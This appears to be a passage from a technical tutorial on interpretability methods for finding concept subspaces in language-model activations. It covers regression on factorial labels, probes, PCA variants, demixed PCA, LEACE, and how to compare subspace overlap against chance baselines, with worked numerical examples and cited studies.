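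If the eight cell means are decomposable, they span at most four dimensions, because the baseline contributes at most one and a factor with n levels contributes at most n − 1. The individual terms are not unique, because adding a vector to every domain term and subtracting it from every register term leaves the sums unchanged. They become unique if each factor's terms must sum to zero, as they do with the codes −1 and +1.

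Real embeddings satisfy the condition only approximately. Trager and colleagues prove that averages of the cell vectors give the closest decomposable set, and that this set is the same for every inner product. The estimated effects therefore don't depend on which inner product is right, although the angles between them do.

Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For the image dataset MIT-States, they replaced the caption vectors for 28,175 possible attribute-object pairs with sums built from only 360 attribute and object vectors. The share of images for which CLIP identified both the attribute and the object rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The sums thus preserved most of the information needed for this task, although CLIP's accuracy was low even with the original vectors.

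Trager and colleagues also relate additivity to CLIP's predictions. CLIP's log-probability for a caption and an image is the dot product of their vectors plus a constant, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. If the image vectors span the whole space, the caption vectors are decomposable exactly when the factors are independent given any image under the model's probabilities. "Green house" is a likely exception, since "green" has a special meaning next to "house". Averaging the vectors for "green" over several objects removed that meaning, and an image generator then produced green-coloured houses.

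### Unequal cells

Unequal cell sizes cause a problem if the effects interact and the regression omits the interaction. Suppose the running example with the extra term has 100 texts for each combination of domain and register. If we remove half of the casual medical texts but keep prose and lists balanced, a regression with only the three main effects now gives (1, 0.9, 0) for register and (2, 0.1, 0) for domain.

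The regression gives the comparison of formal and casual texts a weight of 60% in law, which has 200 texts, and 40% in medicine, which has 150, because the law comparison is more precise. The second coordinate is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9. Adding the dr column restores the average effect (1, 1, 0).

Another solution is to average the texts within each cell and then average the cells with equal weight. This gives the same main effects as a regression with all the interactions, but a small cell with a noisy mean counts as much as a large one. The formula of Trager and colleagues also allows other weights for the levels, for example to match how common legal and medical texts are in use.

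### Encoding directions and reading vectors

The regressions so far predict activations from labels. A linear probe instead predicts a label from the activation, and its weights usually point in a different direction from the concept's effect on activations.

In the running example without the interaction, the encoding direction of domain is (2, 0, 0). Its reading vector w has to recover d and ignore r and s:

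w·(2, 0, 0) = 1, w·(1, 1, 0) = 0, w·(0, 0, 1) = 0

The only solution is (1, −1, 0)/2. Its dot product with (1, −1, −1), the vector for casual medical prose, is 1, and its dot product with (−1, 1, −1), the vector for formal legal prose, is −1. The encoding direction would mix in register, because the first coordinate is 3 for formal medical texts and 1 for casual ones, although both are equally medical.

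The second weight of the reading vector is −0.5 even though domain has no effect on the second coordinate. That coordinate contains only register, and subtracting it removes register from the first coordinate. A nonzero weight therefore doesn't show that the model stores domain in that coordinate. Adding the reading vector to an activation would also be a poor way to make a text more medical, because it would also make the text more casual.

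*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warned neuroscientists about the same mistake. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. The weights that best recover the signal are 1 and −1, so the second sensor's weight is as large as the first's even though it contains none of the signal. In another example, the optimal classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one, because the noise in the two sensors is correlated.

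They also derive a formula for converting a probe's weights into an encoding direction:

a = Σw/v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and v is the variance of the probe's output. In the balanced example, the rows of Σ are (5, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and v is 1. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1, 0)/2 gives (2, 0, 0), the encoding direction of domain.

This conversion doesn't remove confounding. In the dataset with 75% and 25% medical texts, it turns the same reading vector into (2.5, 0.5, 0), the naive domain direction. Haufe and colleagues' general formula converts several probes at once and corrects for correlations between their outputs. Regressing the activations on the labels is simpler if they are available.

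With noise, a probe's weights may not even equal the reading vector. Suppose each coordinate of the balanced example has independent noise with a variance of 1. The least-squares probe for domain then has the weights (4, −2, 0)/11, and register changes its output by a quarter as much as domain does. Removing register's effect completely would require a larger negative weight on the second coordinate, which would add more error from noise than it would remove from register. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe's output depends only on its own concept.

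In a real model with 4,096-dimensional activations, many reading vectors can satisfy a few such conditions. We can choose among them by how much noise they let through. Reading vectors are also useful for removing one concept while leaving another intact.

### Ridge penalties

A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity that the regression minimises. It stabilises the estimates but shrinks them towards zero.

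Regressing activations on labels rarely needs a penalty, since 400 texts are plenty for seven columns. In a balanced design, a penalty multiplies every coefficient by N/(N + λ), which changes the lengths but not the directions. When labels are correlated, the penalty brings back some of the confounding. In the 75% and 25% example with 400 texts, λ = 200 gives a register effect of (0.875, 0.625, 0). Its cosine with domain is 0.81, between the true value of 0.71 and the naive value of 0.89. As λ grows, the direction approaches the naive one.

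A probe needs a penalty or some similar constraint, because 4,096 weights can usually fit 400 labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty has the same effect on the weights as independent noise of equal variance in every coordinate. In the noise-free balanced example, λ = 400 again gives the weights (4, −2, 0)/11. With a very large penalty, the weights point along the difference of means. Probes for the same concept can therefore have noticeably different directions just because their penalties differ, so a comparison of their weights should include the penalties.

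### Explained variance on held-out data

The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared distances from the mean activation)

with both sums taken over all texts and coordinates. In a balanced design without noise, each effect contributes its squared length. With the interaction included, the contributions in the running example are 4 for domain, 2 for register, 1 for shape and 0.25 for the interaction. The three main effects therefore explain 7/7.25, or 97%, of the variance.

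In real activations, the share of variance explained is usually much lower. Houghton and colleagues found that grammatical class explained only 1 to 3% of the variance between individual tokens, while 56 to 72% came from the particular context. The estimated direction can still be reliable when the share is low, because averaging over many texts reduces the unexplained variation. But seven columns of random labels would also explain about 1.8% of the variance in 400 independent texts. It is therefore better to compute R² on held-out items, where useless columns tend to lower it. A few coordinates with very large variance can also dominate R², so Houghton and colleagues first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation.

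When labels are correlated, the variance explained by one factor depends on which other predictors are in the regression. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures a factor's unique contribution as the drop in R² when the regression omits it. It predicts activations from the task, the current token and the model's output scores for the next token. In the deeper layers, the output scores captured information about both the task and the token. Because the output depends on the task, a layer can still encode the task even when the task label's unique contribution is small.

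A stricter test is to hold out whole combinations of levels. Suppose the running example includes the interaction but the dataset contains no formal medical texts. An additive regression on the other cells predicts (3, −0.5, −1) for formal medical texts, but the true value is (3, 1.5, −1). The error is four times the interaction vector, so this test is sensitive even to small interactions.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, ran such a test on 2,458 sentences from dialogues. The labels show which of 47 concepts, such as a location or a film genre, each sentence mentions, and 90 different combinations of concepts occur. They averaged the embeddings for each combination, left out one combination at a time and predicted its average from the others. They compared the results with those for shuffled labels. The retrieval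 columns give the share of predictions for which the correct embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction.

| Embedding model | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled | Retrieval, true labels | Retrieval, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The retrieval results show that sums of concept vectors predict new combinations far better than chance. The cosines are harder to interpret. Llama-2 has the highest cosine, but it still reaches 0.82 with shuffled labels, probably because all its sentence embeddings share a large common component. An untrained BERT model reached 0.988 with true and shuffled labels alike. Subtracting the mean activation before computing cosines avoids most of this problem.

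The same caution applies to the finding by Guo and colleagues that additivity declines in SBERT's last layer. The cosine fell from 0.94 to 0.78, but the cosine for shuffled labels fell further, from 0.83 to 0.49, and retrieval fell only from 62% to 59%. The concepts in these sentences are also correlated, since a cinema's name can reveal its location. The vector for a single concept may therefore include parts of other concepts, even where the sums of these vectors predict well.

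## Turning the fitted effects into subspaces

For a factor with two levels, the regression gives a single effect vector, and the subspace is the line along it. With more levels, the effect vectors may point in different directions, lie almost on one line or consist mostly of noise. A matrix decomposition helps tell these cases apart.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix M as a product of three others:

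M = USVᵀ

If the rows of M are vectors in activation space, the columns of V are orthogonal directions in that space. S is diagonal and contains the singular values, from largest to smallest. The square of each singular value is the sum of the rows' squared coordinates along the corresponding column of V. U contains those coordinates, each divided by the singular value for its direction. No single direction captures more of the total sum of squares than the first column of V, and no k-dimensional subspace captures more than the span of the first k columns.

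Suppose the running example has a third domain, finance, and a fourth coordinate that only domain affects. Let the domain effects be

- law: (−2, 0, 0, −1)
- medicine: (2, 0, 0, −1)
- finance: (0, 0, 0, 2)

The SVD of the matrix with these three rows gives two directions, (1, 0, 0, 0) with a sum of squares of 8 and (0, 0, 0, 1) with a sum of squares of 6. The domain subspace is therefore a plane, and its first direction accounts for 57% of the total sum of squares.

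### PCA of all activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD of a matrix after subtracting the mean row from every row. Applied to the activations themselves, it finds the directions of largest variance, whatever causes that variance.

In the original three-dimensional example, the first principal direction is (0.97, 0.23, 0). Domain contributes 72% of the variance along it and register 28%. The second is (0, 0, 1), the shape direction. The third is (−0.23, 0.97, 0), along which register contributes 72% of the variance and domain 28%. PCA can't return both the domain and register directions because they are 45 degrees apart and principal directions must be at right angles.

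In real data, the wanted concept may not be among the largest sources of variance. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, reanalysed recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys that compared two vibrations. About 90% of the signal variance depended only on the time since the trial began, not on the vibration or the monkey's decision. They measured how well each component isolated one source by calculating the largest share of its variance that came from a single source. This share averaged 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.97 for the first 15 components of their own method, demixed PCA. Language models can have the same problem, as Houghton and colleagues found for grammatical class.

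### ASCA, level means and label covariance

ASCA, short for ANOVA–simultaneous component analysis, avoids the problem by applying the SVD to one fitted effect at a time:

1. Regress the activations on all factors and interactions.
2. For each factor, build an effect matrix M with one row per text, containing the fitted effect of that text's level. For register, the row is (1, 1, 0) for every formal text and (−1, −1, 0) for every casual one.
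3. Compute the SVD of M and keep the first k columns of V as the factor's subspace.
4. Do the same for each interaction.

The result is the k-dimensional subspace that captures the largest share of the factor's fitted effects. Variance from other factors doesn't affect which dimensions are chosen, because the regression has already separated it into other matrices.

PCA of level means is simpler. We average the activations at each level, subtract the mean of these averages and compute the SVD of the resulting matrix, which has only one row per level. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that starts from the differences between all pairs of level means. For L levels, this variant gives the same directions and multiplies every singular value by √L.

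A third method starts from the covariance between activations and labels. Let H be the matrix of activations with the mean subtracted, and let Y have one column per level, with a 1 for each text at that level and a 0 for the others. The method computes the SVD of

C = HᵀY/N

Its first direction is the one along which activations have the highest covariance with any unit-length weighting of the label columns.

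Column j of C is the share of texts at level j times the difference between their mean activation and the overall mean. If the activations are centred, the level means and the label covariance therefore span the same subspace, as long as we keep every dimension with a nonzero singular value. In a balanced design, these two methods and ASCA all return the same directions in the same order.

The methods can keep different directions when some levels are more common than others. If p is a level's share of the texts, PCA of level means weights that level's squared effect by 1, ASCA by p and the label covariance by p². A truncated subspace is therefore tilted most towards the common levels when it comes from the label covariance.

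The methods differ more when the labels of different factors are correlated. In the dataset where 75% of formal and 25% of casual texts are medical, the level means and the label covariance both give (2, 1, 0) for register. ASCA gives the correct direction, (1, 1, 0), as long as its effects come from the joint regression rather than simple averages.

Naowarat and colleagues describe a version that applies the SVD directly to the level means. Unless the activations are already centred, this adds a dimension for the overall mean, which can be very large and carries no information about the concept.

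### Linear discriminant analysis

None of these three methods considers how much activations vary within a level. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for a vector w that maximises the ratio

variance of w·h between levels / variance of w·h within levels

where h is an activation. If G is the covariance matrix of the level means and Q is the average covariance matrix within levels, the solutions are the leading eigenvectors of Q⁻¹G.

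In the running example, we can apply LDA to domain, with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Register and shape vary within each domain, so they contribute to Q, whose rows are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). LDA then gives the direction (2, −1, 0), the same as the least-squares probe in the regression section.

LDA therefore estimates a subspace of reading vectors, not encoding directions. Plotting activations in this subspace shows how well the levels separate, but adding a vector from the subspace to an activation would treat a reading vector as an encoding direction, which is the mistake Haufe and colleagues warned about.

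Including the other factors in Q is also important. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) contrasts this with multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which compares each effect only with the noise. In the example, MANOVA gives (1, 0, 0), so its reading of domain is still affected by register.

### Demixed PCA

Demixed PCA estimates encoding directions and reading vectors together. For each factor it looks for an encoder F, with K rows and q columns, and a decoder D, with q rows and K columns. They minimise the sum over all texts of

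‖e − FDh‖²

Here h is the text's centred activation, and e is the text's row in the factor's effect matrix. The decoder reduces the activation to q numbers, and the encoder turns these back into a vector. Ordinary PCA minimises the same expression with h in place of e. Because e contains the effect of only one factor, the loss penalises anything that other factors or noise add to the reconstruction.

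*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an exact solution in three steps:

1. Regress the effects on the activations, without limiting the rank: A = MᵀH(HᵀH)⁻¹.
2. Apply PCA to the predictions Ah and make the first q directions the columns of F.
3. Set D = FᵀA.

In the noise-free example, this gives domain the encoder (1, 0, 0) and the decoder (1, −1, 0). Applying the decoder to formal medical prose, (3, 1, −1), gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the encoder turns this into (2, 0, 0), exactly the domain effect. ASCA finds the same encoding direction but provides no decoder.

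A shortcut is to start from ASCA, put the directions for all factors and interactions side by side in one matrix, and take its pseudo-inverse, whose rows are the decoders. In the example, this again gives (1, −1, 0) as the decoder for domain. Kobak and colleagues found the shortcut a very good approximation with 10 directions per effect. The components stayed mixed with too few directions, and the decoders fitted noise with too many.

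The encoding directions of one factor are orthogonal to each other, but they need not be orthogonal to those of other factors. An earlier version of demixed PCA required orthogonality between factors too. According to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, that version separated the factors less well and, in one dataset, found no component for the animal's decision.

Demixed PCA needs data for every combination of factor levels. If cells have unequal sizes, we can make them count equally by replacing the activations with cell means and adding the average noise covariance as a separate term. Even with perfect data, the method fails if the main directions of two factors coincide.

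### LEACE

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, was designed for deleting a concept from activations. As Naowarat and colleagues point out, the part it deletes also defines a concept subspace. The procedure is:

1. Compute a whitening matrix W, which transforms the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
2. Multiply W by the label covariance C.
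3. Compute the SVD of WC and let the columns of U be its left singular vectors with nonzero singular values.
4. Form the projection P = W⁻¹UUᵀW.

Subtracting Ph from a centred activation h removes the concept. Among linear maps that leave no covariance between activations and labels, this subtraction changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

With noise of variance 1, the LEACE projection for domain takes the dot product of an activation with (1, −0.5, 0) and subtracts that multiple of (1, 0, 0) from the activation. Formal medical prose, (3, 1, −1), and formal legal prose, (−1, 1, −1), both become (0.5, 1, −1), which removes the domain difference. The mean squared change is 5.5, compared with 6 for setting the first coordinate to zero.

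P is an oblique projection because it removes a component along (1, 0, 0) but determines that component's size with a vector that points in a different direction. This property also helps spare other concepts during removal. However, LEACE does not correct for correlated labels.

### What the methods share

For domain in the balanced example with noise, the methods give these results:

| Method | Encoding direction | Reading vector |
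|---|---|---|
| ASCA, level means, label covariance | (1, 0, 0) | none |
| LDA | none | any multiple of (2, −1, 0) |
| Demixed PCA | (1, 0, 0) | (8, −4, 0)/11 |
| LEACE | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) |

All the encoding directions are the same, and the reading vectors differ only in scale. The LEACE vector's dot product with the domain effect (2, 0, 0) is 2, so it recovers the full effect. The demixed PCA vector's dot product is 16/11, or about 1.5, because a smaller estimate contains less noise.

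The same pattern holds for factors with more levels in a balanced design, if the covariance matrices are invertible and we keep all dimensions. The demixed PCA encoder then spans the same subspace as LEACE and ASCA, and its decoder spans the same subspace as LDA. With fewer dimensions, demixed PCA favours directions that preserve the distances between level means, while LDA favours those that best identify the level. The two methods still gave very similar components in the four neural datasets of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*.

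The choice of method depends mainly on its purpose. ASCA is enough to describe how a concept moves activations, and it is the most reliable choice for a small dataset because it doesn't invert a covariance matrix. The other three methods do invert one, but with 400 texts and 4,096 coordinates the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so they need a ridge penalty, a pseudo-inverse or a step that reduces the number of dimensions first.

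A penalty made almost no difference in the neural datasets. That probably doesn't carry over to language models, because most of the neurons had been recorded in separate sessions, which left only a diagonal noise covariance to estimate. Without enough data or a suitable penalty, the reading vectors fit peculiarities of the sample. For example, LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept, but only for the texts used to fit LEACE. Naowarat and colleagues found that some of the concept remained readable in new data.

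### The rank limit

Because the effects of a factor with L levels sum to zero, they can span at most L − 1 dimensions. The 18 concepts in *Beyond Language* span at most 17 dimensions, and its 6 surface forms span at most 5. The interaction between two factors can span at most the product of their limits, here 17 × 5 = 85. The three limits add up to 107 dimensions, one fewer than the 108 cells.

The regression can find at most L − 1 dimensions for a factor with L levels, but the model may use more. If a model represented formality in one direction for instructions and in another for complaints, the regression would return only the average of the two as the direction for register. Finding more dimensions would require more levels or an analysis of the interaction between register and text type. A factor can also have fewer than L − 1 dimensions. If neutral texts lay exactly halfway between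 formal and casual ones, the three levels of register would span one dimension instead of two.

### How noise enters

Suppose an activation has noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Averaging the activations from 64 texts reduces the variance to 1/64 per dimension, but the squared length of the noise is the sum over all dimensions, 4,096/64 = 64. The noise in the mean therefore has a length of about 8.

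The estimate of an effect of length 8 from 64 texts would have a cosine of only about 0.71 with the true direction. For an effect of length 2, the cosine would be 0.24, and raising it to 0.71 would take 1,024 texts. But along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise in the mean of 64 texts has a standard deviation of only 1/8. We therefore need far fewer texts to measure an effect accurately along a known direction than to find that direction.

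Noise also makes a subspace look larger than it is. The differences among the means of 18 levels span 17 dimensions even if the concept has no effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so each of the 17 directions would account for roughly 6% of the variance in the fitted effects. A rule that keeps enough directions to explain 90% of that variance would keep about 16.

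Noise affects interactions most. In a balanced design, the expected noise in each effect is proportional to the number of dimensions the effect can have, so with 18 concepts and 6 forms, 79% of the noise in the cell means ends up in the interaction. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* estimates the total noise from the variation between repeated measurements, divides it among the effects in this proportion, and subtracts each effect's share before comparing the effects. For texts, the variation between items can be used to estimate the noise.

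### Choosing the number of dimensions

Explained variance can't determine the number of dimensions, because it rises with every direction we add. Three other criteria take noise into account.

To check split-half agreement, we divide the items into two halves and estimate the effects in each. For a direction v from the first half, we multiply each level's coordinate along v in one half by its coordinate in the other and add the products. Independent noise cancels on average, as in the correction by Houghton and colleagues, so we keep directions for which the sum is clearly positive. Testing subspaces is better than requiring each direction to match. In the finance example, the two directions account for similar shares of the effects (57% and 43%), so a little noise could rotate them within their plane without changing the plane.

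**Permuted labels.** We shuffle the labels many times, repeat the SVD each time, and check whether the real singular values are larger than those from the shuffled labels. The shuffling must keep each item's versions together. For domain, we can swap the legal and medical versions of randomly chosen items while leaving register and shape unchanged. We should remove the first direction from the activations before testing the second, since a strong first effect would otherwise inflate the singular values from the shuffled labels.

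**Held-out fit.** For each k, we project the level effects estimated from the training items onto the first k directions and use the result to predict the level effects in new items. We choose the k with the smallest squared error. Adding a direction reduces the error only if the products of its training and held-out coordinates sum to more than half the sum of its squared training coordinates. On average, this requires the signal along the direction to exceed the noise in the training estimate. The criterion is therefore strict, and with a small dataset it will discard real dimensions.

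Held-out fit suits a subspace meant for prediction, while split-half agreement is better for finding weak but real dimensions. Either way, the number of dimensions should be chosen using the items set aside for analysis choices. Kobak and colleagues used a similar check to choose the ridge penalty for demixed PCA. They applied the decoders to held-out trials and measured how well the result reproduced the training averages.

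### Two applications to language models

*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (Nour, McNamee and colleagues, 2025) applied demixed PCA to narratives from 1,100 people, who retold the Cinderella story and described a typical daily routine. An OpenAI embedding model turned each sentence-like unit into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Demixed PCA then separated variation that depends on progress through the narrative in both tasks from variation specific to one task.

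They tested the time component on 10,000 short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they had not used to fit it. It distinguished opening segments from closing segments with 62.9% accuracy, significantly better than random directions did. The task-specific component reached 53.8%, which was not significant. The embeddings therefore contain some information about narrative progress that transfers to new stories, although the accuracy is modest and may partly reflect vocabulary, since both routines and children's stories often begin with waking up and end with going to bed.

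Appapogu and colleagues studied concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They describe each concept as an affine subspace, which has an offset as well as directions:

activation = b + Lq

The offset b is the average activation over the concept's texts, the columns of L are the directions, and q holds the coordinates. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) uses the same kind of model. For animals, b captures what texts about animals have in common, and the directions capture the differences between animals. ASCA and PCA of level means estimate only the directions, because they subtract the average first.

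To test a subspace, Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from it and moved the model's activations towards them while the model answered unrelated prompts. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency, relevance to the prompt and diversity, and the final score combined all four. In Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, five ways of estimating L, including SVD of mean differences, PCA and a linear probe, had average scores between 1.54 and 1.59. Single directions without an offset reached at most 1.04.

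Much of this advantage came from the offset. Points scattered in all directions around b, without any estimated L, still scored 1.39. This baseline did much worse in the three larger models, so the directions mattered more there. Varying the number of dimensions from 1 to 16 made little difference to the affine methods. The estimators' scores differed by less than the variation between data splits, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. Plain PCA also had an easier task than usual, because each dataset contained only texts about one concept.

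For the days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the averages for the seven days. The curve scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, where the affine subspaces reached at most 1.84, but it scored 1.71 in Llama-3.1-8B, below all five affine methods. Even when the days are arranged in a circle, steering along the circle doesn't always work better than steering with the subspace around it.

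### Decompositions without labels

Label-free methods can find directions that the researcher didn't think to vary, but someone has to work out afterwards what the directions represent.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to split a difference of means into its parts. They match each activation from one set of texts, such as answers to medical questions, with the most similar activation from a contrasting set, and take the difference between the two. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network rebuilds each difference as a sum of a few vectors from a learned list, each with a non-negative weight.

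An SVD of the same differences would return directions at right angles to each other, ordered by size, and reconstructing each difference would usually take many of them. The autoencoder's vectors can lie at any angle, so it could in principle recover two concepts that are 45 degrees apart. But it assumes that each concept is absent from most of the differences, and a balanced factorial design violates this assumption because every text has a domain, a register and a shape. The autoencoder's result also depends on two settings that the SVD doesn't have, the number of vectors and how many may be active at once.

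*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the activation space into orthogonal subspaces. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the space so that each activation has a close neighbour within every subspace. A subspace for a single variable, such as the previous word, should contain only a limited set of typical positions, while one that mixes two variables should contain all their combinations, so its points are more scattered. The method starts with many small subspaces and merges pairs that still share a lot of information.

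Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had traced several computations in detail. They replaced one subspace at a time and measured how strongly the effect of a given piece of information was concentrated in a few subspaces, from 0 for an even spread to 1. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.38 and 0.32 for two versions of PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation. So some variables in GPT-2 Small have largely separate subspaces that a method can find without labels. But the method assumes that the subspaces are orthogonal and does not establish this. In the running example, domain and register could not each have their own subspace if the subspaces had to be orthogonal.

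## Measuring the overlap between subspaces

The angles between two concept subspaces show how much they overlap. These angles are easy to compute but harder to interpret, because they also depend on how many dimensions the activations fill, how noisy the estimates are and which inner product the researcher uses. Researchers can also measure overlap by projecting the texts' activations onto a direction and checking which factors explain the scores.

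### Cosines and principal angles

The cosine of the angle between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For domain and register in the running example, this is (2, 0, 0)·(1, 1, 0) / (2 × 1.41) = 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, as in the regression section. The shape direction, (0, 0, 1), has a dot product of zero with each of these directions, so it is at 90 degrees to both.

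Two subspaces have as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors orthogonal to those already chosen from their own subspaces. To compute the angles, we take an orthonormal basis of each subspace (unit vectors at right angles to each other) and use the two bases as the columns of matrices A and B. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

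For example, with finance as a third domain, the domain subspace was the plane of the first and fourth coordinates. Suppose register also has a third level, neutral, which adds a second register direction along a new fifth coordinate. The matrix AᵀB then has the rows (0.71, 0) and (0, 0), so the principal angles are 45 and 90 degrees, which means the two planes overlap partly along one direction and not at all along the other.

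Studies summarise such angles by the smallest angle, the average cosine or the average squared cosine, which in this example are 45 degrees, 0.35 and 0.25. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses the average squared cosine, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. The smallest angle is more sensitive to overlap in a single direction.

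Principal angles don't depend on sign, because a line has no positive or negative direction. The signed cosine is worth keeping for factors with two levels, since it shows, for example, whether formality moves activations towards medicine or towards law.

### What chance alone would produce

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore more than three standard deviations from zero, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes.

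Subspaces with more dimensions overlap more by chance. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the expected average squared cosine between random subspaces with p and q dimensions in a d-dimensional space is max(p, q)/d. The paper compares subspaces from sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds. In GPT-2, the subspaces were so large that chance alone would give an overlap of 0.592, and the measured overlap was 0.683. Pythia-6.9B had a lower overlap, 0.274, but this was more than nine times the 0.029 expected by chance.

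The smallest angle also shrinks as the subspaces gain dimensions. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, it is around 85 degrees. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore compares each pair of concepts with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces that have the same dimensions.

All these baselines assume that every direction in the activation space is equally likely. In real models, most of the variance lies in far fewer dimensions, so even unrelated concepts tend to share some of them. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively fill:

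P = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

The eigenvalues are those of the activations' covariance matrix. If the variance is equal in n directions and zero in all others, P is n. For two random vectors with this covariance matrix, the average squared dot product divided by the product of the average squared lengths is 1/P, so their typical cosine is about 1/√P instead of 1/√d.

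*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured P for user requests in several chat models. In Llama-3.1-8B, P was 97 at the last token of the request and 10 at the special token at the end of the prompt. The typical chance cosine is therefore about 0.10 at the last request token and 0.31 at the special token, compared with 0.016 for random directions in the full space.

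The choice of random baseline can reverse a conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson compared a direction for refusing a request with a direction for the model's moral judgement, using activations at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584-dimensional activations, their cosine was 0.32, about 19 times the typical value for random directions in the full space. But the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations was 0.42, so 0.32 was unremarkable. The cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low cosines as active separation of the two concepts. That is a strong claim, since values as low as those in OLMo and Llama would occur in roughly a fifth to a third of random pairs.

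### Covariance-matched subspaces and permuted labels

To build a covariance-matched baseline, we

1. estimate the covariance of the activations at the layer and token position of interest,
2. draw as many random vectors with this covariance as the first subspace has dimensions, and turn them into an orthonormal basis,
3. do the same for the second subspace and compute the principal angles,
4. repeat this about 1,000 times and compare the real angles with the results.

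The covariance should come from the regression residuals, because otherwise the baseline contains the effects being tested. In the running example, the factors cause all of the variance, and the participation ratio is 49/29, or about 1.7. The typical chance cosine would then be 0.77, so the real overlap between domain and register, 0.71, would look like chance.

A few coordinates with extreme variance can make the baseline useless. In the data that Reblitz-Richardson used for another comparison, one coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and another held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all random vectors pointed along these coordinates, so the 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. For the same reason, the mean differences for ethical and moral content had a cosine of 0.90 in Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing every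 coordinate by its standard deviation before estimating the directions or the baseline. The test should also detect overlap between directions known to be related. It failed this check at OLMo's end-of-prompt token, where related moral directions overlapped less than random ones.

Alternatively, we can permute the labels, which requires no covariance matrix. To test the overlap between domain and register, we permute the domain labels within items, as when choosing the number of dimensions, then re-estimate the domain direction and compute its cosine with the register direction. Repeating this shows how much overlap to expect from an estimate with the same kind of noise but no consistent domain effect.

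Shuffling can still give too low a baseline if it destroys more than the relationship being tested. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found an overlap of 0.698 between six-dimensional subspaces from different model families, compared with 0.025 after shuffling the words. But the shuffling also destroyed information about how far each word was displaced. A baseline that kept these distances and randomised only the directions gave 0.636, so the observed overlap was only 0.063 higher.

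### How noise hides overlap

Noise in thousands of dimensions makes two estimated directions look more separate than they are. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, then approximately

measured cosine = true cosine × r₁ × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines of the estimates with their true directions. In the earlier example of an effect estimated from 64 texts, this cosine was 0.71. Two such estimates would turn a true cosine of 0.71 into 0.35, or 69 degrees. Even two concepts with exactly the same direction would appear to be 60 degrees apart.

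The split-half correction that Houghton and colleagues applied to squared lengths also works for cosines. Let a₁ and a₂ be the estimates of one effect from two halves of the items, and b₁ and b₂ the estimates of the other. The corrected cosine is

(a₁·b₂) / √((a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂))

If a₁·a₂ or b₁·b₂ is close to zero, the data are too noisy to support any conclusion about the angle. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) gives a reliable estimate of a refusal-related direction, derived from a balanced grid of prompts and words. The directions from training and held-out data had cosines of 0.90 to 0.97. Noise of that size would shrink the cosine between this direction and an equally reliable one by only about 3 to 10%.

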